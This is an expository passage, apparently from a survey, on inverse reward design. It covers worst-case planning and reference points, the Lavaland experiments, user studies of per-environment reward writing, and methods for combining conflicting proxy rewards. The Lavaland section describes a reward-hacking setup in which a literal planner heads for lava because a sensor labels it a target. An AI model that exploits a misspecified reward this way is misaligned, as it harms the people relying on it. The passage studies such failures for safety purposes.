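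Penalising both terrains is reasonable even though no single sample does so, because "both costly" was the most probable objective in that posterior, at 0.59, and two samples can easily miss it. The problem grows with the number of terrains. With ten terrains, each costly with probability 0.77 independently of the others, only about 7% of samples would penalise all ten, and a set of 20 samples would include no such sample about 22% of the time. Yet each terrain would almost certainly be costly in at least one of the 20, which is enough for the per-step rule to penalise it.

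The per-step rule is also easier to compute. It gives each state one pessimistic reward, which an ordinary planner can use. Under the whole-route rule, the reward for a step depends on the rest of the route, so the problem is no longer a Markov decision process. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest solving it by linear programming.

Both rules depend on the number of samples. For a given route, the worst of 19 samples falls on average at the 5th percentile of the posterior over its reward, and the worst of 99 falls at the 1st. Hadfield-Menell compares the whole-route rule to Value-at-Risk, which judges a gamble by one of its low percentiles. Drawing more samples for accuracy therefore also makes the robot more cautious. If the prior sets no limit on how bad a terrain can be, the worst case keeps getting worse as samples are added.

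### The reference-point problem

Adding a constant to the features doesn't change the posterior, as explained in the first section, and it doesn't affect a planner that maximises expected reward. But it can reverse a worst-case planner's choice.

Suppose a robot gains 10 points for arriving and loses 1 for each step. It can go straight, which takes 4 steps and crosses 2 tiles of an unfamiliar kind, or take an 8-step detour that avoids them. Hypotheses A and B are equally likely. Under A the tiles are harmless, and under B each one subtracts 3 points. Going straight scores 6 under A and 0 under B, while the detour scores 2 under both, so a worst-case planner takes the detour.

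Now suppose a programmer counts tiles relative to the straight route, so the straight route has a count of 0 and the detour has −2. Under B, the detour now scores 2 + 6 = 8 and the straight route scores 6. Under A, the detour still scores 2 and the straight route 6. The worst case is now 6 for the straight route and 2 for the detour, so the robot drives over the tiles. But the gap between the two routes is the same as before under each hypothesis, so an expected-reward planner prefers the straight route by 1 point with either way of counting.

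Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the extreme case. If a shift sets all the features of one action to zero, a worst-case planner picks that action unless another is better under every sample. They explain that rewards mean something only in comparison with other rewards under the same weights. A score of 6 under A can't be compared with a score of 6 under B until both have a common reference point. They therefore subtract a separate reference value ci for each sample:

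ξ* = argmax over ξ of [ min over i of ( wi·φ(ξ) − ci ) ]

They try three reference values:

- **Initial state.** ci is the score of remaining where the robot starts. If every route looks risky, the robot stays put.
- **Development feature counts.** ci is wi·φ(proxy, E), the score under wi of the behaviour that the proxy produced in development. The robot then tends to choose routes with similar feature counts.
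- **Log normaliser.** ci is log Σ exp( wi·φ(ξ) ), with the sum over all available routes. Subtracting it gives the log of the probability that a nearly optimal planner with weights wi would take the route. A route does well if it compares well with the alternatives under every sample.

The table applies them to the tiles, assuming that the robot arrived in 6 steps without crossing any tiles in development.

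| Reference | Worst case, straight | Worst case, detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, tiles counted from zero | 0 | 2 | detour |
| None, tiles counted from the straight route | 6 | 2 | straight |
| Initial state | 0 | 2 | detour |
| Development feature counts | −4 | −2 | detour |
| Log normaliser | −2.13 | −4.02 | straight |

Each correction gives the same result however the programmer counts the tiles, but not all the corrections give the same result as each other. With the log normaliser, the robot goes straight because the detour loses 4 points if the tiles are harmless, while going straight loses only 2 if they aren't. This is close to minimising the largest possible *regret*, the reward lost by not taking the best route.

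Comparing routes with the initial state and comparing them with the development feature counts give different results when the samples disagree about something familiar. Suppose a stray third sample values arrival at only 1 point. The detour then scores −7 under that sample, so a robot that compares routes with staying put doesn't leave. The development route scores −5 under the same sample. The detour is 2 points worse than the development route under all three samples, so a robot that compares the two routes sets off.

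The tile example suggests that the reference-point problem can arise even when inference is exact. The example lists both hypotheses exactly and involves no sampling, but the choice still changes with the reference point. Hadfield-Menell argues instead that the problem comes from approximate inference and would disappear with a perfect algorithm.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested risk-averse planning in Lavaland, a simulated grid in which a robot moves over dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The true objective is to reach a target quickly, stay off grass and avoid lava. The development maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The experiment compared how often the robot's route entered lava on the test maps under inverse reward design and under a planner that took the proxy reward literally.

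The experiment had four conditions. In the two simpler ones, the robot had ready-made terrain indicators, and the experimenters chose the proxy at random. The *side-effect* condition included an indicator for lava, but no lava appeared in development, so the proxy's lava weight was arbitrary. In the *reward-hacking* condition, two sensors each classified terrain as dirt, grass or target, and their readings always matched in development. In the test maps, one sensor classified lava as target and the other classified it as grass, so a robot that relied on the first would head for the lava.

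In the two harder conditions, lava had no feature of its own. For each cell, the robot received 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer wanted to give 1 point for a target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, but forgot that lava might exist. In one condition, the experimenters fitted a linear reward to the raw numbers from 1,000 examples of the three known terrains. In the other, they built a classifier for those terrains and attached the rewards to its output.

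| Condition | Why the literal planner may enter lava | Result with inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | the proxy's lava weight is arbitrary | fewer routes through lava |
| Reward hacking | lava looks like a target to one sensor | fewer routes through lava |
| Raw observations | the fitted reward gives lava an arbitrary value | much the same pattern as with indicators |
| Classifier features | the classifier may label lava as a target | much harder for every method, including the literal planner |

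Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show the fractions of routes through lava in a bar chart, without exact values. The scale runs to 0.4 for the conditions with indicators and to 0.8 for those without. They attribute the poor results with the classifier to two causes. A map has many cells, so the classifier is fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for a target. Inference is also harder because its terrain data has already been transformed by the classifier.

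Before the main experiment, they compared six planners, pairing the whole-route and per-step rules with each of the three reference values. The choice of rule made the biggest difference, and the per-step rule was substantially more robust. They suspect this was because the posterior samples were few and imperfect, as in the example with ten terrains. The development feature counts worked best as the reference, probably because the test maps resembled the development maps and usually offered a similar route. They expect the best reference to depend on the situation.

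They made this comparison on the same side-effect and reward-hacking tasks that they later used in the main experiment, so the main results for those tasks may make the method look somewhat better than it is. The experiment also didn't test a robot that planned with the posterior mean, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the inference and how much from the caution. Judging from the mathematics, the robot probably needed both when lava had its own indicator, because the inference makes the lava weight uncertain, but an expected-reward planner would ignore that uncertainty.

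The machine learning conference NeurIPS published the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. One NeurIPS reviewer called its domains "simple toy MDPs" (Markov decision processes). The reviewer thought they worked as illustrations but wanted to see a real-world problem with a reward from a human. Another reviewer asked what the error bars in the main chart meant.

### What caution costs

The Lavaland experiment counted only contact with lava, so a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their planner avoids new things whether they are good or bad, and give a giant pot of gold as an example. Suppose an unfamiliar object is worth 100 points with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. Its expected value is 89, but a worst-case planner with both values among its samples avoids it. The probabilities affect the planner's choice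 only by influencing which values it samples.

A milder approach subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the expected reward. Suppose crossing a tile of unknown reward is worth 8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and going around is worth 5 for certain. With a penalty of two standard deviations, crossing counts as 2, so the robot goes around. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) compared several such planners and got the best results by subtracting the variance of a route's reward. But while the robot was still unsure of the objective, it took very safe routes that earned much less reward. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) infers a posterior from demonstrations instead of proxies, and tests both planning with the posterior's mean and risk-sensitive planning that uses its spread.

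A designer can choose how cautious the robot should be by setting the size of the penalty, but these methods still need a reference point. In the tile example, subtracting the variance makes the robot take the detour with one way of counting tiles and go straight with the other. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers a softer version of the per-step rule. It reapplies a risk measure to the posterior at each step, but the measure need not be the minimum and could instead be, for example, the average of the worst tenth of cases.

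Caution may matter less as evidence accumulates. In *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026), the gain from penalising uncertainty fell from 0.053 to 0.004 as the sample size grew. With the least data, the learner chose a poorly documented action 49% of the time without the penalty and 23% with it. With the most data, those rates were 2% and 0.1%. But that uncertainty was about the values of actions under a known objective, and more data reduced it. More proxy rewards written for maps without lava don't reduce the uncertainty about lava, so a cautious robot would keep avoiding lava, and the pot of gold too.

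To escape this, the robot needs information from another source. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential. In the pot-of-gold example, a correct answer would raise an expected-reward planner's expected value from 89 to 90, so the question is worth asking only if asking it reduces the planner's reward by less than 1 point. A worst-case planner would gain far more, because the answer would usually let it collect 100 points it would otherwise give up.

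*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes an agent that relies on trusted mentors instead. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a very large loss, −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and could lose a lot. If its expected value drops to −1 or below, it hands control to a mentor. It also hands over control at random times, less often as it gains experience. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, on all but a shrinking fraction of steps, and that its own planning never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has caused it. A mentor could therefore introduce the agent to the pot of gold by picking it up first.

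This agent maximises expected reward whenever a mentor isn't in control, so its caution comes from the prior rather than from a worst-case rule. The same approach would work in Lavaland. If the prior made unknown terrain bad on average, a robot planning with the posterior mean would avoid lava without any special treatment of risk, and there would be no reference-point problem. But someone would have to decide how bad unknown terrain is likely to be. Ebtekar and Cohen's guarantees are for an idealised agent that no computer can run exactly. They also assume that safe mentors are available and that the agent observes its true rewards, whereas a robot in inverse reward design has only the proxies.

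*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent without a mentor. At each turn, the agent can abstain and receive 0, or act and receive a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. Similar situations have similar rewards, so the agent can explore cases close to familiar ones, where it can be sure that a mistake won't be catastrophic. In very unfamiliar cases, it abstains. The cap on rewards makes this policy reasonable, because abstaining forgoes at most 1 point per turn. If the possible gains were as large as the possible losses, the case for always abstaining would be much weaker.

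## Do people design better rewards when they write one for each environment?

Splitting the task added no information in the grass-and-gravel example, so it helps only if people find the separate rewards easier to write, or write them better. Ratner and colleagues tested this in two user studies. On average across the two studies, participants took 51.4% less time to write one reward per environment than to write a joint reward, and they rated the process 84.6% higher for ease of use. The robot's regret in new environments was 69.8% lower. In follow-up experiments, the advantage shrank or disappeared for some kinds of environment.

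### The slider task

The first study used a grid world with five kinds of terrain. Participants saw maps with a desired route and adjusted sliders that set the reward weights. They could compare the robot's current route with the desired one and try again. Ratner and colleagues had produced the desired routes by optimising a hidden true reward, so they could calculate regret exactly.

All 30 participants did the task both ways, with the same five maps. In the independent condition, they saw one map at a time and set the sliders separately for each. In the joint condition, they saw all five maps together and looked for one setting that worked on every map. Ratner and colleagues then measured regret on 100 new, randomly generated maps.

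In the second study, 60 participants designed rewards for a simulated robot arm with seven joints that moved around a table, a vase and a person. They used four sliders to set the weights on the arm's distance from the person's head, the person's torso, the vase and the table. In both studies, participants also rated each design process on six statements about its speed, difficulty and frustration, and Ratner and colleagues averaged these ratings into one ease-of-use score.

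### Why joint design needs two baselines

In independent design, the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the robot treats these rewards as evidence about the true objective instead of optimising them directly. Either departure from usual practice could explain lower regret, so Ratner and colleagues compared independent design with two versions of joint design.

| Condition | What the participant writes | What the robot optimises |
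|---|---|---|
| Independent | one reward per environment | posterior mean from all five rewards |
| Nominal joint | one reward for all environments | that reward, taken literally |
| Augmented joint | the same single reward | posterior mean from that reward |

The nominal baseline is what an engineer would do today, so comparing against it shows whether switching to independent design is worthwhile. The augmented baseline uses the same kind of inference as independent design, so the remaining difference comes from dividing the work. In the grid world, the inference lowered the regret of the joint rewards, but independent design still had significantly lower regret.

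The studies show that designing rewards separately helps when Bayesian inference combines them. They had no condition in which the robot averaged the five rewards, so they don't show how much worse averaging would have done.

The table gives the test statistics. F measures the difference between the two processes relative to the variation among participants, and p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the processes were equal.

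| Independent against joint | Grid world, 30 people | Robot arm, 60 people |
|---|---|---|
| Time | F(1,30) = 4.61, p = .04 | F(1,59) = 10.97, p < .01 |
| Regret, nominal baseline | F(1,30) = 10.32, p < .01 | F(1,59) = 38.66, p < .0001 |
| Regret, augmented baseline | F(1,30) = 15.33, p < .001 | F(1,59) = 54.68, p < .0001 |
| Ease of use | F(1,30) = 33.63, p < .0001 | F(1,59) = 40.76, p < .0001 |

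All eight comparisons favour independent design, though the time saved in the grid world is the least certain result. Ease of use rose by 84.6% on average, but the gain differed greatly between the two studies. In the grid world, the mean rating rose from 2.35 to 5.49, an increase of 134%. If the average gives both studies equal weight, the increase for the robot arm was only about 36%.

### Where the advantage shrinks

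Ratner and colleagues ran three follow-up experiments in the grid world, each with 80 people in four groups of 20. Independent design took 25.7% less time and led to 43.6% less regret on average, a smaller advantage than in the main studies. The choice of maps may explain part of the difference. For the first study, they had picked five maps, none of which contained every terrain, because a real robot rarely encounters all conditions at once.

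One follow-up varied how many of the five terrains appeared on each map. Independent design tended to do better when a map had three or four terrains, but the two processes performed about the same with two or with all five. With two terrains, the trade-off is simple enough that joint design is also easy. With all five, the designer has to consider every weight on every map, so working on one map at a time doesn't reduce the number of weights to consider at once.

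The evidence is strongest for ease of use. Four terrain counts and two design processes make eight conditions, or 28 possible pairs. After a correction for testing all 28, the preference for independent design was still significant at three and four terrains (p < .0001 and p < .02). The differences in time and regret were not significant after this correction, only in the comparisons that Ratner and colleagues had planned in advance.

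Another follow-up used 3, 5, 7 or 9 maps. Independent design had lower regret overall (F(1,161) = 9.68, p < .01) and higher ratings (F(1,161) = 20.65, p < .0001), but it saved a significant amount of time only with five maps. Hadfield-Menell explains that with few maps a joint reward is easy enough to find, while with many, the time spent on separate tasks adds up. It would be unwise to treat five as the ideal number, because Ratner and colleagues had made no prediction for this experiment and groups of 20 could easily be too small to reveal a moderate difference.

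### Why harder environments can give better rewards

The remaining follow-up varied the size of each map's feasible reward set and the size of the sets' intersection, which contains the rewards that work on every map. Participants in the independent condition spent less time on maps with larger feasible sets (F(1,568) = 14.98, p < .0001). Participants in the joint condition also seemed to spend less time when the intersection was larger, but the trend was weak (p = .11).

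Smaller feasible sets took more work but led to lower regret (F(1,163) = 38.69, p < .0001). Suppose a slider sets the grass penalty anywhere from 0 to 10, and the true penalty is 3 per cell. Each step loses 1 point. The designer could work with either of two maps:

- **Easy map.** The robot can take 4 steps with 2 on grass, or 6 steps that avoid grass. It takes the desired clean route for any penalty above 1, so 90% of the slider works.
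- **Hard map.** The robot can take 4 steps with 2 on grass, 6 steps with 1 on grass, or 10 steps that avoid grass. The middle route is best under the true penalty, but the robot takes it only if the penalty is between 2 and 4, so 20% of the slider works.

A designer who moves the slider at random will usually succeed on the first try on the easy map and need several attempts on the hard one. But success on the hard map narrows down the penalty much more. If all values in the feasible set are equally likely, the posterior mean is 5.5 for the easy map and 3 for the hard one.

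The robot now chooses between a 4-step route with 1 step on grass and an 8-step route that avoids grass. Under the true penalty, the short route loses 7 points and the long one loses 8. A robot that learned a penalty of 5.5 calculates a loss of 9.5 for the short route, so it takes the long one and has a regret of 1. A robot that learned a penalty of 3 takes the short route and has no regret.

Small feasible sets also reduce the benefit of dividing the work, because designing a reward for one map becomes almost as hard as designing one for all of them. Independent design lowered regret significantly for maps with large feasible sets (p < .0001), but for maps with small feasible sets the improvement was smaller and not significant. The method works best when it is easy to find a reward for each map alone but hard to find one that works on all of them.

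These comparisons use few maps. Ratner and colleagues sorted sets of five maps into four categories, by the size of the feasible sets and of their intersection, and then picked one set at random from each category. Part of a difference between categories could therefore come from some other feature of the chosen sets.

### What the participants didn't have to do

Ratner and colleagues list one limitation of their study, that they showed participants the desired route. A real designer has to work out what the robot should do before choosing weights that make it do so. Showing the route removed differences in how people interpret the task. But because participants didn't have to decide what mattered, it also removed some of the mistakes that inverse reward design is meant to handle, such as forgetting about lava.

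It also conflicted with the observation model, which assumes that designers are less likely to make mistakes that lose more *true* reward. The participants never saw the true reward. If their robot strayed from the drawn route, they could see the deviation but not how much true reward it lost. The studies therefore don't test whether designers' errors follow the assumed pattern, though they do show that the inference gave useful results anyway.

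In the grid-world study, participants always did the independent condition first. Ratner and colleagues point out that this may have put independent design at a slight disadvantage, because participants had more practice by the time they reached the joint condition. But participants may also have been tired or bored by then, which would have favoured independent design. The robot-arm study varied the order, after a pilot had shown strong learning effects, and its results also favoured independent design. The order alone is therefore unlikely to explain the advantage.

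The tasks were small, with five terrains or four weights, and the features were already defined. Ratner and colleagues recruited participants in the United States on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks. Professional roboticists might be better at balancing five environments at once, and would then gain less from writing a separate reward for each.

### How practitioners tune rewards by hand

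Experts do struggle with this kind of task, although the evidence comes from different experiments. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same habit in research on self-driving cars. Researchers described how they had designed the rewards for eight publications, and in every case they had started with a linear reward and adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily.

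Booth and colleagues also watched 30 experts, mostly graduate students, design a reward in one-hour sessions. The task was a version of Singh and colleagues' grid with food and water, where the aim is to avoid hunger. The experts set four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, and the reward had to work wherever the food and water were. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the final rewards led to the right behaviour, but only 47% did with food and water in opposite corners.

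This is effectively joint design, and many of the rewards worked only in the easier layouts. Booth and colleagues take this as support for inverse reward design. Their experiment didn't include separate rewards for each layout, so it shows that experts have trouble with joint design, but not that independent design would solve the problem.

Most of the experts (83%) made the same mistake of rating how good each state was without considering how rewards add up over time. One gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and negative values for the other two states. The best strategy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. The observation model doesn't account for this bias, and writing a separate reward for each layout wouldn't remove it unless the designer noticed the resulting behaviour.

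A reward can also suit one learning algorithm and fail with another. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents performed with them, then ranked them again after changing how much the agents valued later rewards. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07. Ratner and colleagues avoided this problem by using planners to find the best route for each reward. If a learning algorithm produces the behaviour, the inference would need a record of both the algorithm and the environment.

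Recent studies have looked at ways to help the designer. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, asked 11 practitioners to choose between two ready-made rewards for the food-and-water task. They picked the better one 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to 93% when they also saw a score for how well each reward agreed with a domain expert's ranking of 12 example runs. The experiment didn't count the time the expert needs to produce that ranking. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 11 practitioners tuned the reward weights for a simulated Moon landing from scratch, which is closer to the slider task. Six of them saw the agreement score as they worked.

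Guided practice can also help beginners. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, had 20 novices use a slider to reward individual movements of a robot arm. During training, half of them saw the ideal reward beside their own. This guidance improved the robot's learning by 89% on the skill they practised and by 70% on another skill. Ratner and colleagues' participants had no such training, so their difficulties with joint design may partly reflect inexperience. Sliders seem easy to use. The 12 workshop participants in *MyoInteract* (2026) found them intuitive for setting up learning tasks, and most of their suggestions were about changing the reward weights, for example to make movements less jittery.

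In all of these studies, people set or chose the rewards. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), by contrast, language models wrote the rewards, and people only judged from videos whether the robot had followed a given specification. Such judgements are reliable only when what matters is visible. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two raters judged from video whether robots had completed their tasks. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.78 for simple manipulation tasks, but at only 0.36 for tasks such as scratching a patient's arm, where success depends on contact force. Participants in Ratner and colleagues' studies could check a route by comparing two lines on a screen, but a designer who has to judge force by eye could approve a harmful movement in every environment, and the inference would count each approval as evidence that the movement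 was good.

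## What can be done when two reward functions contradict each other?

Two proxy reward functions contradict each other when no plausible objective makes both probable. Very different weights are not enough for a contradiction. In the grass-and-gravel example, one proxy had a zero where the other had a penalty, but an objective that penalised both terrains made both proxies probable. When two proxies do contradict each other, at least one observation model must be wrong, and multiplying the likelihoods can give a confident answer that neither proxy supports.

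*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of an assistant booking a flight for its owner, Alice. She said she wanted the shortest flight, which gives a *speed reward* of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. In the past she usually preferred cheaper flights, which gives a *price reward* of −9 per dollar and −1 per hour.

| Flight | Speed reward | Price reward | Average |
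|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −50 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −35 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −50 |

The speed reward selects the 1-hour flight and the price reward selects the 9-hour flight. Krasheninnikov and colleagues explain how such conflicts arise using the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may have said it only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily and choose cake in moments of weakness. The assistant has confidently inferred the wrong reward from either her words or her behavior, but it can't tell which.

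### Why the product gives false confidence

Suppose the analyst assumes that each proxy weight equals the true weight plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. With a flat prior, multiplying the two likelihoods gives each true weight a normal posterior with mean −5 and variance one half.

Let a be the true penalty per dollar and b the penalty per hour. The 5-hour flight beats the 2-hour flight when 4a > 3b. Under the posterior, 4a − 3b has mean 5 and standard deviation 3.54, so this happens about 92% of the time. The 2-hour flight is best in nearly all the remaining cases. The 1-hour or the 9-hour flight is best in only about 4 draws in a million, although they are the only two flights that are best under the proxies.

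Even the best-fitting objective, −5 for each weight, explains the proxies badly, because every written weight is 4 standard deviations away from it. The product of the likelihoods at that point is about e^−32 times what it would be if the proxies agreed. Normalising the posterior removes this factor, so the posterior is exactly the same as if both proxies had been (−5, −5).

The false confidence matters most when the assistant can ask Alice a question. Under this posterior, the 5-hour flight has an expected score of −35, and learning Alice's true weights before booking would raise the expected score by only about 0.13 points. If the assistant instead believes that one of the two proxies is exactly right, with even odds on each, the mean weights are still −5 and −5, so it would book the same flight without further information. But an answer from Alice would now raise the expected score from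 −35 to −18, so the question is well worth asking.

### Multiplying or mixing distributions

Statisticians face the same choice when they combine the opinions of several experts. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) reviews three rules. *Linear pooling* averages the probabilities, *geometric* or *logarithmic pooling* takes their geometric mean, and *multiplicative pooling* multiplies them. The last two need rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. Bayesian inference from independent proxies is multiplicative pooling when the prior is flat.

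The table gives an example in which each source is almost certain, and the two disagree.

| What Alice wants | Stated wish | Past bookings | Linear | Logarithmic | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed first | 0.98999 | 0.00001 | 0.495 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| A balance | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Price first | 0.00001 | 0.98999 | 0.495 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Both sources give a balance a probability of 1 in 100, but multiplying the two distributions and normalising raises it to 0.83. This happens because each source gives the other's most probable objective a much lower probability than 1 in 100.

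In logarithmic pooling, a near-zero probability from one source works almost like a veto. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists the lack of a veto as a disadvantage of linear pooling. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), logarithmic pooling typically performs better than linear pooling on real-world data, perhaps because low probabilities have more influence on the result. A veto helps if the source has good reasons for it, but it can rule out the true objective if the source is confidently wrong.

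Logarithmic pooling is less extreme than the product because it doesn't count the sources as separate pieces of evidence. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) gives a general formula that raises each distribution to a power before multiplying. If the powers add up to 1, the result is the same whether new evidence arrives before or after pooling. But with normal distributions, the result is still a compromise, only wider than the product. For the flights, powers of one half keep the mean at −5 and double the variance to 1, so the 5-hour flight still has an 84% probability of being best, and the two extreme flights together have only about 0.1%.

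Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling may be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of tracking the truth. When two proxies conflict, however, an even mixture is roughly the posterior of someone who thinks that exactly one of them is informative and has no idea which.

Another remedy keeps the product but changes the assumed error distribution. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) explains that standard light-tailed priors always lead to a compromise with conflicting data, while a heavy-tailed prior has essentially no influence when it conflicts with the data. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) recommends heavy tails for the same reason, provided they barely change the result when the sources agree. If the errors in Alice's weights follow a Cauchy distribution, which makes large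 errors far more common than a normal distribution does, the posterior for each weight has two peaks, at about −1.1 and −8.9. Each peak is 4.5 times as high as the density at −5. Because both proxies have heavy tails, the posterior keeps both possibilities instead of discarding one proxy.

### Four desiderata for the combined distribution

Krasheninnikov and colleagues judge a distribution over reward functions by how well an agent can use it. Their agent maximises expected reward and can learn more about the reward later, but must act in the meantime. For example, a household robot should be able to bake a cake before it has learned how its owner wants the walls painted. They propose four desiderata for a distribution that such an agent will use.

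The distribution should include every *mix-and-match reward*, which takes each weight from one proxy or the other. If each weight has a small, independent chance of being wrong, then wherever the proxies differ, one of them is probably right. For the flights, this adds (−1, −1) and (−9, −9) to the original two rewards. The number of rewards doubles with each weight on which the proxies differ, so two proxies that differ on ten weights produce 1,024.

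The posterior should also include intermediate tradeoffs. Alice might value an hour at $2, between the rates in the two proxies. A distribution that covers these rates gives every flight some chance of being the best, so the assistant has a reason to ask her.

The distribution should be *informative* where the proxies agree. In the strong form of this property, if both proxies lead to the same count of some feature, every reward in the distribution leads to that count. For example, if both proxies make a robot wash dishes with soap, the robot doesn't have to ask about soap. The medium form applies only if the proxies lead to the same counts for all features, and the weak form applies only if all the mix-and-match rewards lead to the same counts for all features.

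Finally, the distribution should be *balanced*, meaning that rewards drawn from it should lead to the two proxies' behaviours about equally often. Otherwise the agent will try much harder to keep one option open than the other.

Making the posterior more informative conflicts with including many reward functions in it. An agent that places more trust in what the proxies agree on has less protection if they are wrong in the same way.

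### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

The method that Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose, *Multitask Inverse Reward Design* (MIRD), mixes behaviours instead of weights. It assumes that each proxy leads to nearly optimal behaviour for some task in the current environment, though perhaps a different task for each proxy. It draws one sample from the posterior as follows:

1. Draw a share b between 0 and 1 from a beta distribution. The experiments used a version that favours shares near 0 and 1.
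2. Simulate a set of trajectories with a nearly optimal planner. For each trajectory, the planner optimises one proxy with probability b and the other with probability 1 − b.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to fit a single reward to the whole set, as if one agent with one objective had produced it.

Repeating these steps gives a distribution over rewards. Their main theorem says that for every reward w in it, the feature counts satisfy

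φ(w) = α · φ(p1) + (1 − α) · φ(p2), with α between 0 and 1

where p1 and p2 are the proxies. The feature counts of the simulated set are a weighted average of the counts that the two proxies produce. The fitting method, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, finds a reward that reproduces the average counts of its data, provided that the planner is as reliable as the one that produced the data. The result therefore lies on the line between φ(p1) and φ(p2).

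If the two proxies lead to the same count for a feature, every point on the line has that count, so MIRD is informative in the strong sense. If the beta distribution is symmetric, both proxies contribute equally on average, so MIRD is also balanced.

The theorem also implies that an agent optimising any reward drawn from the MIRD posterior does no worse, on average, than if it had followed the worse of the two proxies. This is because the true reward is a weighted sum of the feature counts, so along the line it is lowest at one of the ends. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this bound the best possible for a method of this kind. It doesn't cover an agent that optimises the posterior mean, because optimising the mean can lead to behaviour that optimising any single sample would not.

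MIRD can also miss a good compromise without violating the bound. If Alice's true weights are −5 and −5, both extreme flights score −50, and the 5-hour flight scores −35. With a nearly perfect planner, MIRD only simulates the extreme flights, so no sample from it reliably selects the 5-hour flight. Alice does no worse than she would with the worse proxy, but she scores 15 points less than she would on the 5-hour flight.

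Fitting one reward to both extremes can also produce strange weights. Suppose half of the simulated bookings are 1-hour flights and half are 9-hour flights, with almost nothing in between. A reward that penalises both money and time can't explain this, because the 5-hour flight matches the average duration of the two extremes and costs less than their average price. At a rationality of 1, the best fit adds about 2.3 points for every dollar and every hour. This reproduces the simulated bookings, but an assistant that optimised it would readily choose a new flight that cost $20 and took 20 hours. Krasheninnikov and colleagues distinguish reusing a reward in the same environment, where only the behaviour has to be right, from transferring it to a new one, where the distribution has to contain the true reward.

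### How the alternatives compare

They compare MIRD with several simpler methods. The *additive* method adds the two proxies, and the *Gaussian* method is the product of normal distributions described above. *Convex combinations* draw a share b and average the two proxies' weights in the proportion b to 1 − b, and *uniform points* picks one of the mix-and-match rewards at random. Another variant, MIRD with independent features (MIRD-IF), simulates trajectories from all the mix-and-match rewards instead of only the two proxies.

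For the flights, these methods lead to very different choices. The table assumes a nearly perfect planner and the same beta distribution as the experiments.

| Method | 9 hours | 5 hours | 2 hours | 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gaussian | almost 0% | 92% | 8% | almost 0% |
| Convex combinations | 23% | 33% | 16% | 29% |
| Uniform points | 25% | 50% | 0% | 25% |
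| MIRD | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Convex combinations do best here, because they give every flight a substantial chance. But this depends on having only two features. With more features, a single share b changes all the tradeoffs together, so the method can't combine an intermediate rate for one pair of features with an extreme rate for another.

The next table shows which desiderata each method meets in general, according to Krasheninnikov and colleagues.

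| Method | Informative | Mix-and-match rewards | Intermediate tradeoffs | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | medium | no | no | no |
| Gaussian | no | yes | yes | no |
| Convex combinations of the proxies | medium | no | no | roughly |
| Convex combinations of mix-and-match rewards | weak | yes | yes | roughly |
| Uniform points | weak | yes | no | yes |
| MIRD | strong | no | no | yes |
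| MIRD-IF | weak | yes | yes | yes |

No method meets all of them. The Gaussian method's "yes" for mix-and-match rewards also overstates how well it handles them. A normal distribution has some density everywhere, but in the flight example the density at either proxy is about e^−32 times the density at the midpoint.

Convex combinations miss strong informativeness because they average weights without accounting for the resulting behaviour. Suppose the 1-hour and 9-hour flights leave from the city airport, the 5-hour flight leaves from a distant one, and neither proxy depends on the airport. Alice would fly from the city airport under either proxy alone, but from the distant one under their average. Under MIRD she would still fly from the city airport, which is better if the airport matters to her and worse if it doesn't.

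### A planner that keeps options open

An agent that is unsure about its objective should avoid destroying things it might later need. Krasheninnikov and colleagues adapt *attainable utility preservation*, a method that penalises an agent for reducing its ability to earn other rewards. They define the impact of action a in state s as

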